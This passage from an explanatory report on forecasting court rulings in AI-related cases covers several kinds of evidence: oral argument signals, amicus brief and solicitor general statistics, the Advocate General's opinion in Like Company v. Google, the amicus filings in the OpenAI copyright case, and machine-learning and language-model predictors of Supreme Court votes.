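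Argument data improved vote predictions in First Amendment cases but left them unchanged or slightly worse in cases about economic activity, the category that normally includes copyright. This suggests a forecaster would learn more from an oral argument about whether a state may force AI developers to publish information than from one about fair use. But the term had only four First Amendment cases, too few to rely on.

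Language models can now also simulate justices' questions. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) describes a test on 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024, where models had to generate what a particular justice would say next. A good simulator could help a lawyer prepare, but it could not replace the real argument as a forecasting signal, because a simulation run beforehand contains only what was already public about the case and the justices.

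### *Chatrie* and other recent arguments

Oral argument can also give a clear but wrong signal of the outcome. *Chatrie v. United States* concerned geofence warrants, which police use to get location records for phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) recounts that the Associated Press thought after the argument that the Court was inclined to allow the warrants. The justices had not seemed to accept Okello Chatrie's claim under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. The Court later ruled 6–3 that the government had conducted a search when it obtained Chatrie's location records.

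The ruling only partly contradicted the press forecast, because police may still search with a valid warrant. Whether geofence warrants would survive was a separate question from whether the Court would find that a search had occurred. The justices can seem to oppose a party on the practical result while accepting one of its main legal points. A forecaster should decide whether to predict the result or the legal point before listening to the argument.

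*Chatrie* is one of three examples that open Feldman's analysis of 56 signed decisions and 495 votes from the term that began in October 2025. Oral argument in *Louisiana v. Callais*, a case about race and voting districts, correctly indicated that the conservative majority would weaken the Voting Rights Act. In *Trump v. Barbara*, it correctly indicated that President Trump's limits on birthright citizenship would fail, but it was less clear which justices would form the majority. Feldman chose the three cases to show different ways an argument can turn out, so two correct readings out of three does not measure how often oral argument predicts the ruling.

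Feldman's analysis compares several measures, including the words and speaking turns directed at each side, each justice's questioning, ideology scores and the rule of always picking the petitioner. That rule is hard to beat because, according to Feldman, petitioners have historically won at least 66% of the time. Feldman also notes that a model can predict most of the votes in a case correctly and still name the wrong winner if it is wrong about the justices in the middle.

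Questions may predict the grounds of a ruling better than they predict the winner. *When the Transcript Predicts the Opinion*, which compares arguments with decisions from the same term, suggests that the legal distinction the justices keep returning to sometimes matters most. In an AI case, that distinction could be between training on purchased books and training on pirated ones. A developer planning a product may care more about how the court makes that distinction than about which party wins.

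### Justice-by-justice questioning since 2021

The Court has changed its format since most of this research was done. Before 2020, the justices interrupted the lawyers whenever they wanted. During the pandemic, they heard arguments by telephone and took turns asking questions in order of seniority. When they returned to the courtroom in October 2021, they went back to open questioning but added a second round, in which each justice in turn may ask further questions after a lawyer's regular time runs out.

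The added round of questions makes the old formulas unreliable. Epstein and colleagues estimated the effect of 25 extra questions when each side got an average of 56. If a longer argument means more questions for both sides, a gap of 25 is less unusual and should count for less. A forecaster can reduce this problem by using each side's share of the questions or words instead of the difference between the two sides.

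The justices' questions were getting longer even under the old format. Between 1979 and 2007, the number of words in them almost doubled, from about 2,150 to 4,220 per case, while the number of questions rose by only 8%. Epstein and colleagues link the change partly to Breyer, a former law professor who joined the Court in 1994 and used more words than any other justice. Breyer also directed many more words at respondents than at petitioners. A forecaster should therefore compare each justice's questions with that justice's usual pattern, since an imbalance that would have been a signal from another justice was normal for Breyer.

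Giving each justice a guaranteed turn probably makes their questions easier to interpret. Under the old format, a justice might say little because colleagues were using up the time. Now a justice who passes has probably heard enough, though that could be because the case seems easy or because someone else has already asked the question. Thomas, once almost silent, has asked questions regularly since the telephone arguments, but argument data barely improved Stiglitz's predictions of Thomas's votes.

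Johnson and colleagues, Epstein and colleagues, and Dickinson all studied arguments from before the change. Stiglitz's test term came after it, so the improvement from 71% to 82% is a better guide to current arguments, despite the small sample. The improvement does not show whether the new round made the justices more predictable, because Stiglitz's model was trained on arguments in both formats and the test did not separate the two rounds.

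### Arguments in the courts of appeals

Most AI disputes are still in the lower courts, but all the evidence above comes from the Supreme Court. Epstein and colleagues discuss the courts of appeals only in theory, where they expect persuasion through questions to work better because judges handle more cases on a wider range of subjects and so are more likely to defer to a colleague who knows the field. On a panel of three, a judge also needs to persuade only one other judge to form a majority.

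If that is right, questions from a judge with expertise in copyright or computer law deserve extra weight. But it is harder to learn what is normal for a particular judge. According to a National Law Review article on AI prediction tools, the record of past opinions, questions and votes is often thinner for lower-court judges than for the justices. Appeals courts also generally publish recordings instead of official transcripts, so a forecaster may have to work out who is speaking.

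The Supreme Court usually reverses, so argument data helps mostly by identifying affirmances. In the courts of appeals, which usually affirm, the valuable signal is one that identifies a reversal. These courts decide most appeals without hearing argument. The cases they do hear are probably closer than average, so the reversal rate for all appeals may be too low as a base rate for them.

A forecaster could provisionally use the ratios from the large Supreme Court sample. If a civil appeal has a 13% chance of reversal, harder questioning of the side defending the decision would raise that chance to about 18%, based on the ratio of 1.5. Harder questioning of the side that appealed would lower it to about 9%. An unexplained stay order changes the forecast by about as much.

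What the judges say can justify a larger change to the forecast. If two of the three judges press the same weakness and the lawyer has no answer, the forecaster has evidence about a majority of the panel, which a total count of questions does not provide. Repeated questions from a single judge are weaker evidence, especially when the forecast already accounts for that judge's earlier opinions.

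## Amicus briefs, government positions and Advocates General

Judges also hear from people outside the case, but most of these views are of little use to a forecaster. At the Supreme Court, one extra amicus brief changes a side's chance of winning by only about two percentage points, while a brief from the federal government is associated with a change of about 15 points or more. At the European Union's top court, an official adviser called the Advocate General proposes a ruling before the judges begin deliberating.

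### What the number of briefs predicts

Kearney and Merrill (2000), in *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court*, examined all 6,141 cases the Court heard in its 1946 to 1995 terms. They compared cases with no amicus briefs, in which the petitioner won 60% of the time, with cases in which amicus briefs supported only one side. Collins (2004), in *Friends of the Court*, studied 4,836 cases from the 1953 to 1985 terms, using a logistic regression that controlled for the Court's ideology, the parties' resources and several other factors.

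The table shows how much the petitioner's chance of winning changed, in percentage points. The last two rows cover briefs from the solicitor general, the federal government's lawyer.

| Outside support | Kearney and Merrill | Collins |
|---|---|---|
| One brief for the petitioner, none for the respondent | +7 | +2 |
| Two for the petitioner, none for the respondent | +11 | +4 |
| Three for the petitioner (or more, in Kearney and Merrill), none for the respondent | −1 | +5 |
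| One for the respondent, none for the petitioner | −4 | −2 |
| Two for the respondent, none for the petitioner | −10 | −5 |
| Three for the respondent (or more, in Kearney and Merrill), none for the petitioner | −4 | −7 |
| Solicitor general supports the petitioner | +17 | +15 |
| Solicitor general supports the respondent | −26 | −24 |

Kearney and Merrill were puzzled that a lead of three or more briefs helped less than a lead of two, but the drop may be noise. They had only 121 cases with a lead that large on the petitioner's side and 112 on the respondent's, so chance could move either rate by about nine points up or down. Collins's steadier figures fit within that range.

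Even the smaller leads may not have helped by themselves. When Kearney and Merrill accounted separately for briefs from the solicitor general, the states, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the AFL-CIO labor federation, the remaining leads no longer had a statistically significant effect. Either too few cases were left to detect one, or the apparent effect of having more briefs came from having these particular supporters.

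In Collins's model, each brief multiplies the odds of the side it supports by about 1.1, so one more brief for the petitioner would raise a 70% chance of reversal to 72%. The number of organizations that signed a brief made no measurable difference.

Collins also suggests that briefs become repetitive as they accumulate, because a three-brief lead helps the petitioner less when both sides have many. The petitioner's chance of winning is 77.1% with three briefs against none, but 74.8% with twelve against nine. Yet a three-brief lead helps the respondent slightly more as the totals grow, which repetition can't explain. Both patterns are consistent with the model giving each respondent's brief slightly more weight than each petitioner's, but that difference is well within the margin of error.

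Collins's full model, which included the solicitor general's briefs, predicted 67% of outcomes correctly, while always picking the petitioner would have been right 65% of the time.

### Who files

In *Knox v. SEIU* (2012), a dispute over union fees, two amicus briefs supported the union and one supported its opponents. The union lost, and five justices accepted a challenge to precedent that neither party had made but that appeared in the brief supporting the opponents. *Quality Over Quantity* (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Hitt, 2013) uses the case to argue that it matters who files as well as how many do.

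They measured a group's power by its position in a network. Two groups are linked if they have signed the same brief, and a group scores highly if it has many links to well-connected groups. Each side's score in a case is that of its most powerful supporter. They then compared these scores with the justices' votes from 1946 to 2001.

A powerful supporter made no detectable difference when the liberal side had at least three more briefs than its opponent. When neither side had a large lead in briefs, a big increase in a supporter's power (two standard deviations) moved the chance of a favorable vote by one to three percentage points. The solicitor general's support moved it by about 15 points.

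The average combines opposite reactions from liberal and conservative justices. As the power of the liberal side's strongest supporter increased from its minimum to its maximum, a fairly liberal justice's chance of voting for that side rose from 74% to 83%, while a fairly conservative justice's fell from 46% to 39%. Conservative justices may have treated a well-known liberal group's support as a sign of which side to oppose.

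The network score is an odd measure of power, though. The five top-scoring groups of the 1950s include the perfume houses Chanel and Caron, with identical scores. Firms that sign one very large joint brief probably get top scores whether or not any justice respects them. A better measure of reputation might show a larger effect.

The filer's motives may matter too. *Assessing the Influence of Amici on Supreme Court Decision Making* (Mann and Fronk, 2021) studied 386 cases from the 2013 to 2018 terms and found that briefs from academics, think tanks and others with less of a financial motive had much more noticeable effects than briefs from businesses and trade associations. SCOTUSblog counted 103 briefs by scholars that the Court cited in the ten terms through 2024–25, but questions whether such briefs inform the justices or merely support conclusions they had already reached.

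### Briefs against the filer's usual interest

Lawyers often give extra weight to a brief from an unexpected ally, and the likelihood ratio shows why that could be right. Suppose a publishers' association would support a copyright owner in 95 of 100 strong cases and 90 of 100 weak ones. Its brief has a ratio of about 1.06, which is almost no information. Suppose a technology group would support a copyright owner in 10 of 100 strong cases but only 2 of 100 weak ones. Its brief would have a ratio of 5. (All four numbers are invented.)

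The main studies contain no direct evidence that a brief filed against the filer's own interest helps the side it supports. Mann and Fronk's result is the closest, but a professor with no money at stake is disinterested, which is different from filing against one's own interest. The conservative justices' reaction to powerful liberal groups shows that a predictable supporter can hurt a party's case, but not that an unexpected one helps it.

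Before using such a brief, a forecaster should check that it really is a surprise, because an organization's name can be a poor guide to its usual position, and a company may have a less obvious stake in the result. If the brief is a surprise, a ratio slightly above 1 is reasonable.

### Why counts mislead

Lawyers in major cases commonly ask sympathetic organizations to file amicus briefs, so a high count may reflect a well-organized legal team. The appeals judge Richard Posner complained in 1997 that most amicus briefs came from the parties' allies and repeated the parties' arguments, "in effect merely extending the length of the litigants' brief."

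Groups also file for reasons unrelated to the chance of winning. Collins notes that joining a brief is a cheap way for an organization to show its members that it is active and build relations with similar groups.

In important cases, both sides usually attract amicus support. *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), on whether conversations with a psychotherapist should be confidential in federal court, was a rare exception. Fourteen briefs, mostly from professional bodies in mental health and social work, supported confidentiality, and none opposed it. The side favoring confidentiality won. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, wrote that the imbalance was not surprising because no self-interested organization exists to defend the search for truth in court. Kearney and Merrill found no other case in fifty years with such a one-sided count.

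The number of briefs per case has also grown. The average case had about 1.2 briefs in Collins's data and nearly 12 in Mann and Fronk's. The older estimates mostly compare cases with one or two briefs to cases with none, and such cases are now unusual. Something similar may have happened at the stage when parties ask the Court to take a case. Buckeye Institute's *The Power Players Behind Supreme Court Petitions* quotes research on four terms between 1968 and 2007 that found the influence of briefs at that stage had "steadily declined" as their number grew.

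Collins tested another common suspicion, that groups prefer to join the side that looks likely to win. If so, the briefs would predict the ruling without influencing it. Collins predicted each case's winner without using the briefs, then compared the number of briefs on each side. The predicted winners had an average of 0.619 briefs and the predicted losers 0.615, so Collins concluded that groups either do not pick winners or are bad at it.

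That test is weak, because Collins's model was barely better than always picking the petitioner. An experienced lawyer who reads the papers may recognize a strong case that the model misses. But petitioners and respondents attracted almost equal numbers of briefs, even though petitioners won 65% of the cases. Groups that wanted only to be on the winning side would have supported petitioners more often. The evidence is slightly against the suspicion that groups choose the side they expect to win.

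### The text of the briefs

The wording of briefs might be more informative than their number. Sim, Routledge and Smith (2014), in *The Utility of Text*, used the briefs in 2,074 cases from the 1990 to 2012 terms to predict how the justices would divide. Their method represents each document as a mixture of topics. It treats the parties' briefs as the facts of the case and the amicus briefs as attempts to shift attention from some topics to others.

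The researchers scored their models on pairs of justices, checking whether each model put the two on the same side or on opposite sides.

| Model | Pairs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Assume the Court is unanimous | 71.4% |
| Justices' views by topic, with the parties' briefs | 67.1% |
| The same, with amicus briefs added | 69.0% |
| The same, assuming that amici write to win votes | 74.2% |

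Simply adding the text of the amicus briefs left the model worse than a guess that all the justices would agree. The model beat that guess, by less than three points, only with the extra assumption that each group chooses its emphasis to win as many votes as possible but is penalized for straying far from the facts. The score measures how the Court splits, not which side wins, so a forecaster could not turn 74.2% into a probability of reversal.

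*What Social Science Can Teach Us Regarding Briefing* describes how researchers anticipated the 2023 ruling against Alabama's voting map by analyzing the text of thousands of briefs. Journalists called the ruling a shock, and the Court's earlier stay in the case had suggested the opposite outcome. One correct forecast is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the method would give false alarms.

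### Courts of appeals

There is less evidence from the lower courts, partly because the briefs are harder to find. ProMarket's *The Robust Impact of Judicial Lobbying on the Development of Business Law* (2024) describes a study of state courts in which researchers had to collect the briefs by hand because users can't search for them in the main legal databases.

A doctoral thesis by Bryan Black (2018) found that in the federal courts of appeals, the amount of information outsiders gave the judges mattered more than the type of group that provided it. This seems to conflict with research on the Supreme Court, where the filer's identity matters. However, appeals judges have many more cases and less time for each, so they may have more use for additional information. Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues cite another study in which conservative appeals judges responded to the number of briefs on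 either side, while liberal judges did not.

Black also found that when outsiders had filed briefs in a court of appeals, the losing party was more likely to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Heavy amicus interest in *xAI v. Bonta* would therefore make the Ninth Circuit's ruling less likely to end the dispute over temporary relief, whichever side wins.

### The solicitor general

A brief from the solicitor general is a much stronger signal than one from any other group. In Kearney and Merrill's data, petitioners won about 76% of their cases when the solicitor general supported them and about 34% when the solicitor general supported the respondent. The states, the ACLU and the AFL-CIO were less successful as amici.

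| Filer | Change in win rate when supporting the petitioner | Change in petitioner's win rate when supporting the respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitor general | +17 points | −26 points |
| States | Not statistically significant | −9 points |
| ACLU | +6 points | Not statistically significant |
| AFL-CIO | Not statistically significant | −14 points |

Kearney and Merrill found that, with other factors held constant, the solicitor general's support for the petitioner roughly doubled the odds of reversal, and support for the respondent cut them by nearly half. Collins found somewhat larger effects, with the odds multiplied by about 2.5 and 0.4. By Kearney and Merrill's estimates, a 70% chance of reversal becomes 82% if the government supports the petitioner and 54% if it supports the respondent.

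The government also does well when it is a party. The odds of reversal doubled when it was the petitioner and fell by about half when it was the respondent. These figures are consistent with the 76% win rate for government petitioners that Epstein and colleagues found in cases up to 2007.

One explanation for this record is that the government chooses its cases well. As with its emergency applications, it can take only its most promising losses to the Supreme Court. It can also choose when to file as an amicus, and it supported one side or the other in about one in seven of Kearney and Merrill's cases. If government lawyers are good at predicting the justices, this selection could produce a strong record even if their arguments changed no votes.

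The results for respondents are hard to explain this way. When the government is the respondent, the other side has brought the case and the justices have agreed to hear it. The government may settle or concede some of its weakest cases, but it has far less choice of cases than a petitioner, and it still does much better than other respondents.

Persuasion, or at least skill, probably accounts for part of the advantage. The political scientist Kevin McGuire found that the office's success came almost entirely from its lawyers having more Supreme Court experience than their opponents. The justices may also trust lawyers who appear before them often and would face consequences for misleading them. But experience improves a lawyer's choice of cases as well as their arguments, so McGuire's finding does not fully separate persuasion from case selection.

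The distinction affects a prediction only if the office changes its behavior. If the office's record depends on choosing cases carefully, an administration that files more often for political reasons should expect a lower success rate, though the decline might be slower if the record depends on trust. Research cited by Box-Steffensmeier and colleagues also found that a justice is less likely to support the solicitor general's position as the ideological distance between them grows.

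Petitioners supported by the solicitor general had an advantage of about 30 percentage points in the decade to 1965, but 13 points in the decade to 1995, where Kearney and Merrill's study ends. A forecaster should therefore recalculate the advantage for the current Court before relying on it.

These figures also cover only one office's filings in one court. Justice Department filings in trial courts and courts of appeals, such as those in xAI's suit against Colorado, come from a wider range of lawyers and go to judges who also see the department in routine cases. For these filings, a forecaster should start with a ratio closer to 1 and look more closely at the department's reasons.

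### The Advocate General and *Like Company v. Google*

The Court of Justice of the European Union mostly answers questions about EU law that national courts send it during a case. In many of these cases, an Advocate General publishes an opinion before the judges deliberate, independently proposing how the Court should answer. Unlike an amicus or the solicitor general, the Advocate General does not represent an interest. The opinion doesn't bind the judges. After they rule, the national court decides the dispute in line with the ruling, which also binds other national courts facing a similar problem.

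An opinion is therefore closer to a draft ruling than to a brief. Lawyers generally expect the Court to agree with its Advocate General more often than not. But an agreement rate would not show how much the opinion influences the judges, because they and the Advocate General read the same law and would often reach the same answer independently. The rate also depends on what the researcher counts as agreement, since the judges may accept the proposed result for different reasons, or accept one recommendation and reject another.

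*Like Company v. Google*, the Court of Justice's first case on generative AI, shows why that matters. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news websites, claims that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini reproduced the articles in answers to users between June 2023 and May 2024. A Budapest court sent four questions to the Court of Justice in April 2025, and the Court heard the case on March 10, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered an opinion on November 3.

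The press release, Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarizes the advice on the two main issues:

- **Training.** The Court should refuse to answer the two questions about training. There is no evidence that Google trained its models on Like Company's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publishers' right covers. In case the judges disagree, Szpunar adds that EU law generally allows training under its exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material.
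- **Chatbot answers.** A chatbot that retrieves an article and reuses it in an answer can infringe the publisher's right. Whether it does depends on how the chatbot got access, for example by bypassing a paywall, and on whether the answer recognizably reuses the article's wording so that the user no longer needs to read the original. Merely reporting the facts is allowed.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) is mostly favourable to companies that train models. Szpunar accepts that training involves copying protected works but considers the copying generally exempt. News coverage gave more attention to the second issue. Reuters reported in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026) that Gemini's use of publishers' articles to answer queries may breach copyright rules.

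If the judges follow the opinion completely, they will not rule on training. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 75% chance that they decline to answer the training questions, and an 80% chance that they find training generally lawful if they do answer. The forecast should then be 75% for no ruling on training, 20% for a ruling that it is generally lawful and 5% for a ruling that it is not. Whatever the probabilities, the forecaster can't use the opinion to answer a question such as "Will the EU's top court allow AI training?" before deciding how to treat a judgment that leaves the issue open.

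A similar problem affects the questions about chatbot answers. The Hungarian court would still have to apply Szpunar's proposed test to Google's conduct, so Like Company could lose even if the Court adopted the test in full.

The judges began deliberating only after the opinion, so the lack of a judgment in early December was no signal of disagreement.

### The 56 briefs in *In re OpenAI*

On November 6, 2026, Judge Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs on whether OpenAI and Microsoft made fair use of copyrighted works. Kang (2026), in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*, thinks this is probably a record for a copyright case in a trial court. The totals come from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that filed in support of the defendants, as did Kang's organization, Authors Alliance. The examples in the table come from Hendrix.

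| Side supported | Briefs | Some of the filers |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs | 29 | Association of American Publishers, News/Media Alliance, Recording Industry Association of America, SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guilds, PEN America |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 19 | Electronic Frontier Foundation, Public Knowledge, American Library Association, NetChoice, the AI companies Midjourney and Runway |
| Neither | 8 | Wikimedia Foundation, the law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag |

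The plaintiffs have ten more supporting briefs than the defendants. If each extra brief multiplied their odds of winning by 1.1, as in Collins's model, ten would multiply those odds by about 2.6. A forecaster who started at 50% would then give the plaintiffs a 72% chance.

Using the estimates from Collins or from Kearney and Merrill to predict Judge Stein's ruling from a count of amicus briefs would be a serious mistake. Collins's estimate comes from cases that averaged about 0.6 briefs per side, and Kearney and Merrill found no clear benefit from leads larger than two briefs. Both studied the Supreme Court, whose nine justices are free to change the law. Stein is a single trial judge who must follow Supreme Court and Second Circuit precedent however many briefs are filed.

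Most of the filers also support the side one would expect. Publishers, record companies and unions of writers and actors support the copyright owners, while technology associations and other AI developers support OpenAI. Their briefs only confirm the already obvious fact that both industries think the case is important.

A few names look more surprising. Authors Alliance supports the defendants, but it has long favored broad fair use, and Kang counts it among the "fair use stalwarts". Jim Albrecht, a former Google news executive, joined a brief for the plaintiffs, but one former executive is weak evidence, especially since he no longer speaks for the company.

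Hendrix notes that in one brief counted as neutral, the Human Consent Foundation and Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, say they advocate no outcome but argue that licenses for AI training are workable. This argument helps the plaintiffs, because a working market for licenses makes it easier to show that unlicensed training costs them money. Counting one or two such briefs for the plaintiffs would increase their lead in the number of briefs without making them more likely to win.

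A likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.1 in the plaintiffs' favor is enough for the whole count, and would move a 50% forecast to 52% at most.

The briefs are more useful for predicting the grounds on which Stein may rule. At least 44 of the 56 discuss "market dilution", the theory that AI-generated works harm authors by flooding the market with competitors, even if no AI work copies a particular book. The judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* was the first to set out this theory. The Association of American Publishers warns of a flood of AI-generated books, while Authors Alliance calls the theory an attempt to treat "ordinary competition" as copyright harm.

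Only the question of whether a licensing market exists drew more comment. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues that one does and lists deals between AI companies and rights holders, including OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press and the publisher Axel Springer. A judge can check facts like these, and they may matter more than another statement of support.

The two theories would affect developers differently. If Stein finds harm because developers could have bought licenses, developers can reduce their risk by buying them. If he relies on market dilution, a developer might also need to limit what its models produce. A forecaster should therefore estimate separately the chance that he adopts each theory, and the briefs from both sides are a good source of arguments.

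## Statistical models and language models that predict rulings

A forecaster can train a model on past cases to estimate how much weight each signal should get, instead of setting the weights by hand. In one Supreme Court term, the best-documented model predicted 82% of cases correctly, compared with 73% for always predicting reversal. Such scores can be too high if the model had access to information from after the ruling. Most of them also come from Supreme Court cases, while most AI disputes are in lower courts.

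### From decision trees to random forests

Theodore Ruger and three co-authors ran the best-known early test in the Supreme Court term that began in October 2002. They compared an algorithm's predictions with those of 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who predicted only cases in their own fields, before oral argument. The algorithm used classification trees, which are flowcharts of simple questions that a computer derives from past cases. It used six facts about each case: the circuit it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner, the type of respondent, whether the lower court's decision was liberal or conservative, and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim.

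Stiglitz reports that the trees predicted 75% of cases correctly and the experts 59%. Part of that gap comes from scoring each expert separately. When the majority view among the experts on a case counted as their prediction, they got 66% right. The trees and the experts were about equally good at predicting individual votes, so the trees presumably did better on the votes that decided close cases.

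Ruger's method worked only for one fixed set of nine justices. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) built a model that could handle changes in the Court's membership. It is a random forest, which trains many decision trees on different random samples of the data and averages their predictions. Its inputs, drawn from a database of cases that researchers coded by hand, include the parties, the issue, the lower court and the Court's reason for taking the case, as well as how often each justice had voted to reverse, dissented or taken the liberal side. To predict each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained the forest only on earlier terms. It predicted 70.2% of about 28,000 cases correctly.

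Aaron Kaufman and co-authors used boosted decision trees, a method that adds trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They also included information from oral argument. But like Dickinson, they split their cases into training and test sets at random, which can inflate the score.

The table includes Stiglitz's reruns of two of these methods on the term that began in October 2024.

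| Method | Original test | Votes right | Cases right | Cases right in the 2024 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger's classification trees | 2002 term | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Legal experts, scored individually | 2002 term | 68% | 59% | Not tested |
| Katz and colleagues' random forest | 1816–2015 | 72% | 70% | 75% |
| The same, using only facts known at argument | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 73% |
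| Kaufman's boosted trees | 2005–2015 | Not tested | 74% | Not tested |
| Always predicting reversal | 2024 term | 65% | 73% | 73% |

In the 2024 term, neither of the older methods beat the simple rule when limited to what a forecaster knows on the day of argument. The forest gained its extra two points when its inputs included the time between argument and decision. A forecaster who updates while waiting for the ruling can legitimately use that information, since quick rulings are often unanimous, but nobody has it on the day of argument.

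The 70% figure for 1816 to 2015 is also hard to compare with modern scores, because the Court affirmed in about 60% of cases over that period but mostly reverses today.

A model by Guimerà and Sales-Pardo is sometimes cited for a higher accuracy, 83% of votes. It predicted each justice's vote from the other eight votes in the same case (*DRAssist*, 2025), which a forecaster would not have before the ruling.

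### How Stiglitz's model works

Coding a term's cases by hand takes a team months. Stiglitz's model instead works from the lower court's decision, the briefs of the parties and amici, and the transcript of oral argument. The data begin with the 2010 term, Justice Kagan's first, and cover about 1,000 decisions and 9,000 votes. Stiglitz trained the model on the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term.

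Stiglitz first used leading language models to extract selected features from the documents, because useful details would be lost if all the raw text went into the model. These features include the legal questions at stake, the consequences of choosing one rule over another, how often each justice questioned each side, and how hostile the questions were. The model gets no press commentary, human predictions or information about when the Court ruled, so its forecast is one that could be made at the end of oral argument.

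The predictor is Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta lets anyone download and modify. Stiglitz fine-tuned it, or trained it further, to estimate the probability that a given justice will vote to reverse in a given case. The fine-tuning took three to four hours on a single chip because it used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original model fixed and trains a much smaller set of added parameters.

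With so few cases, the model could easily memorize its training data instead of learning patterns that apply to new cases. The quality of the data mattered more than the exact training settings. In an early version, fixing an error that had garbled some of the training data raised accuracy by two to four percentage points. Stiglitz runs the model several times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the results to make each estimate more stable.

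A simulation then uses the nine probabilities to draw a set of nine votes 10,000 times. The share of sets with a majority for reversal is the forecast probability of reversal. This forecast depends on how closely the justices' votes are linked. If each justice has a 60% chance of voting to reverse, the chance of a majority is 73% when they vote independently and 60% when they always vote together.

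Stiglitz links the votes through a shock that all the justices share, using a method called a one-factor Gaussian copula. In its standard form, justice *i* votes to reverse in a draw if

√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ < Φ⁻¹(pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for that justice, and Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share pᵢ of the area to its left. Z is the shared shock and εᵢ is the justice's own, both drawn from the same bell curve. ρ sets how strongly the votes are linked, from 0 for independent votes to 1 for complete dependence on the shared shock. Stiglitz chose ρ using validation data, cases held back for tuning the model.

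In this standard form, the shared shock pushes all nine justices in the same direction. The form therefore poorly describes a case in which the same fact would make a conservative justice more likely to reverse and a liberal justice less likely.

### Scores and missed affirmances

The model's five-case lead over always predicting reversal comes entirely from the nine cases in which it predicted an affirmance, seven of them correctly. Coin tosses would get at least seven of the nine right about 9% of the time, so luck could explain the lead.

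The model's Brier score was 0.17 for votes and 0.16 for cases. Giving every case a 73% chance of reversal would have scored about 0.20, so the model's score for cases is about a fifth lower, a modest improvement. Stiglitz compares the score for votes with 0.35, the score for predicting reversal with certainty every time, which is easy to beat.

Stiglitz also measured calibration by sorting the forecasts into bands and comparing the average forecast in each band with how often the event happened. The average gap was about 6 percentage points for votes. It was 9 points for cases, which were sorted into only three bands because there were so few cases.

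Every forecast the model made with at least 75% confidence was correct. If its forecasts follow the bell curve that Stiglitz fitted to them, there were about 14 of these. A well-calibrated forecaster would probably have got two or three of them wrong, so either the model's confidence levels were slightly too low or its perfect record was luck.

The model is weakest at predicting affirmances and got only 7 of the 15 right. One it missed was *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Court unanimously upheld the law that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Stiglitz lists four other unanimous affirmances that the model missed, but a table in the same article allows for only three errors in unanimous cases, so one of the counts must be wrong. When the evidence in a case is weak, the model predicts reversal, the usual result.

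In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check visitors' ages. The model had also wrongly predicted that Justices Thomas and Alito would vote against the law. Stiglitz suggests that the model had learned from earlier cases that conservative justices use the First Amendment to strike down regulation, and applied that pattern to a regulation that conservatives favored. A forecaster could make the same mistake about a free-speech challenge to a state law on AI-generated sexual images.

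### Accuracy by issue and month

Stiglitz's published rates are detailed enough to work out how many cases the model got right in each area of law.

| Main issue | Cases | Right when always predicting reversal | Right with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic activity | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| Criminal procedure | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| First Amendment | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Judicial power | 12 | 9 | 11 |
| All others | 14 | 12 | 14 |
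| Total | 56 | 41 | 46 |

In cases about economic activity, a category that normally includes copyright, the model predicted reversal all 16 times. Its predictions therefore added no information beyond the base rate, and half of the affirmances it missed were in this category. If the Supreme Court took a case on AI training and fair use, a prediction of reversal from this model should barely change the forecast.

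The model did better in judicial power cases, which concern what courts may review. It may therefore help predict rulings on threshold questions in AI cases, such as whether a company has standing to sue. But its lead in the judicial power category was only two cases.

Stiglitz suggests that accuracy may be low in areas where the law leaves judges more discretion. Litigants' behavior could also explain the pattern. Criminal defendants have so much to lose that they pursue weak claims that a company would settle.

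The model was also more accurate on cases decided in June (90%) than on those decided from March to May (67%). The Court tends to leave its most controversial cases until June, and Stiglitz suggests that these are easier to predict because the justices divide along familiar lines. Nobody knows on the day of argument when the Court will rule, but by the start of June a forecaster knows which cases are still undecided. If the pattern holds beyond one term, the forecaster could trust the model slightly more on those cases.

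Stiglitz has also been posting live predictions for the term that began in October 2025. The article describing the model is dated April 27, 2026, before that term ended, and its scores come only from the 2024 term.

### General-purpose language models

A forecaster can ask a general-purpose language model how a court will rule without training it first. Amit Haim and co-authors did this with several models for the Supreme Court's 2023 term. According to Stiglitz, the models predicted 76% to 82% of cases correctly, slightly below human crowds that term. The best of them roughly matched Stiglitz's specially trained model, although on a different set of cases.

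Josh Blackman, who helped build the random forest, writes in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) that AI "has completely obliterated all of our work" and that an AI agent's prediction will be far more accurate than one from the old algorithm after hours of preparation. He gives no scores, but he has little reason to exaggerate the failings of his own model.

In a broader test, *Predicting the Court*, Stillwell and Harrington (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 to predict every argued case of the 2025 term. Some of the predictions were surprisingly accurate, but they conclude that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy on individual votes reflected the Court's ordinary ideological alignment rather than analysis of the particular case.

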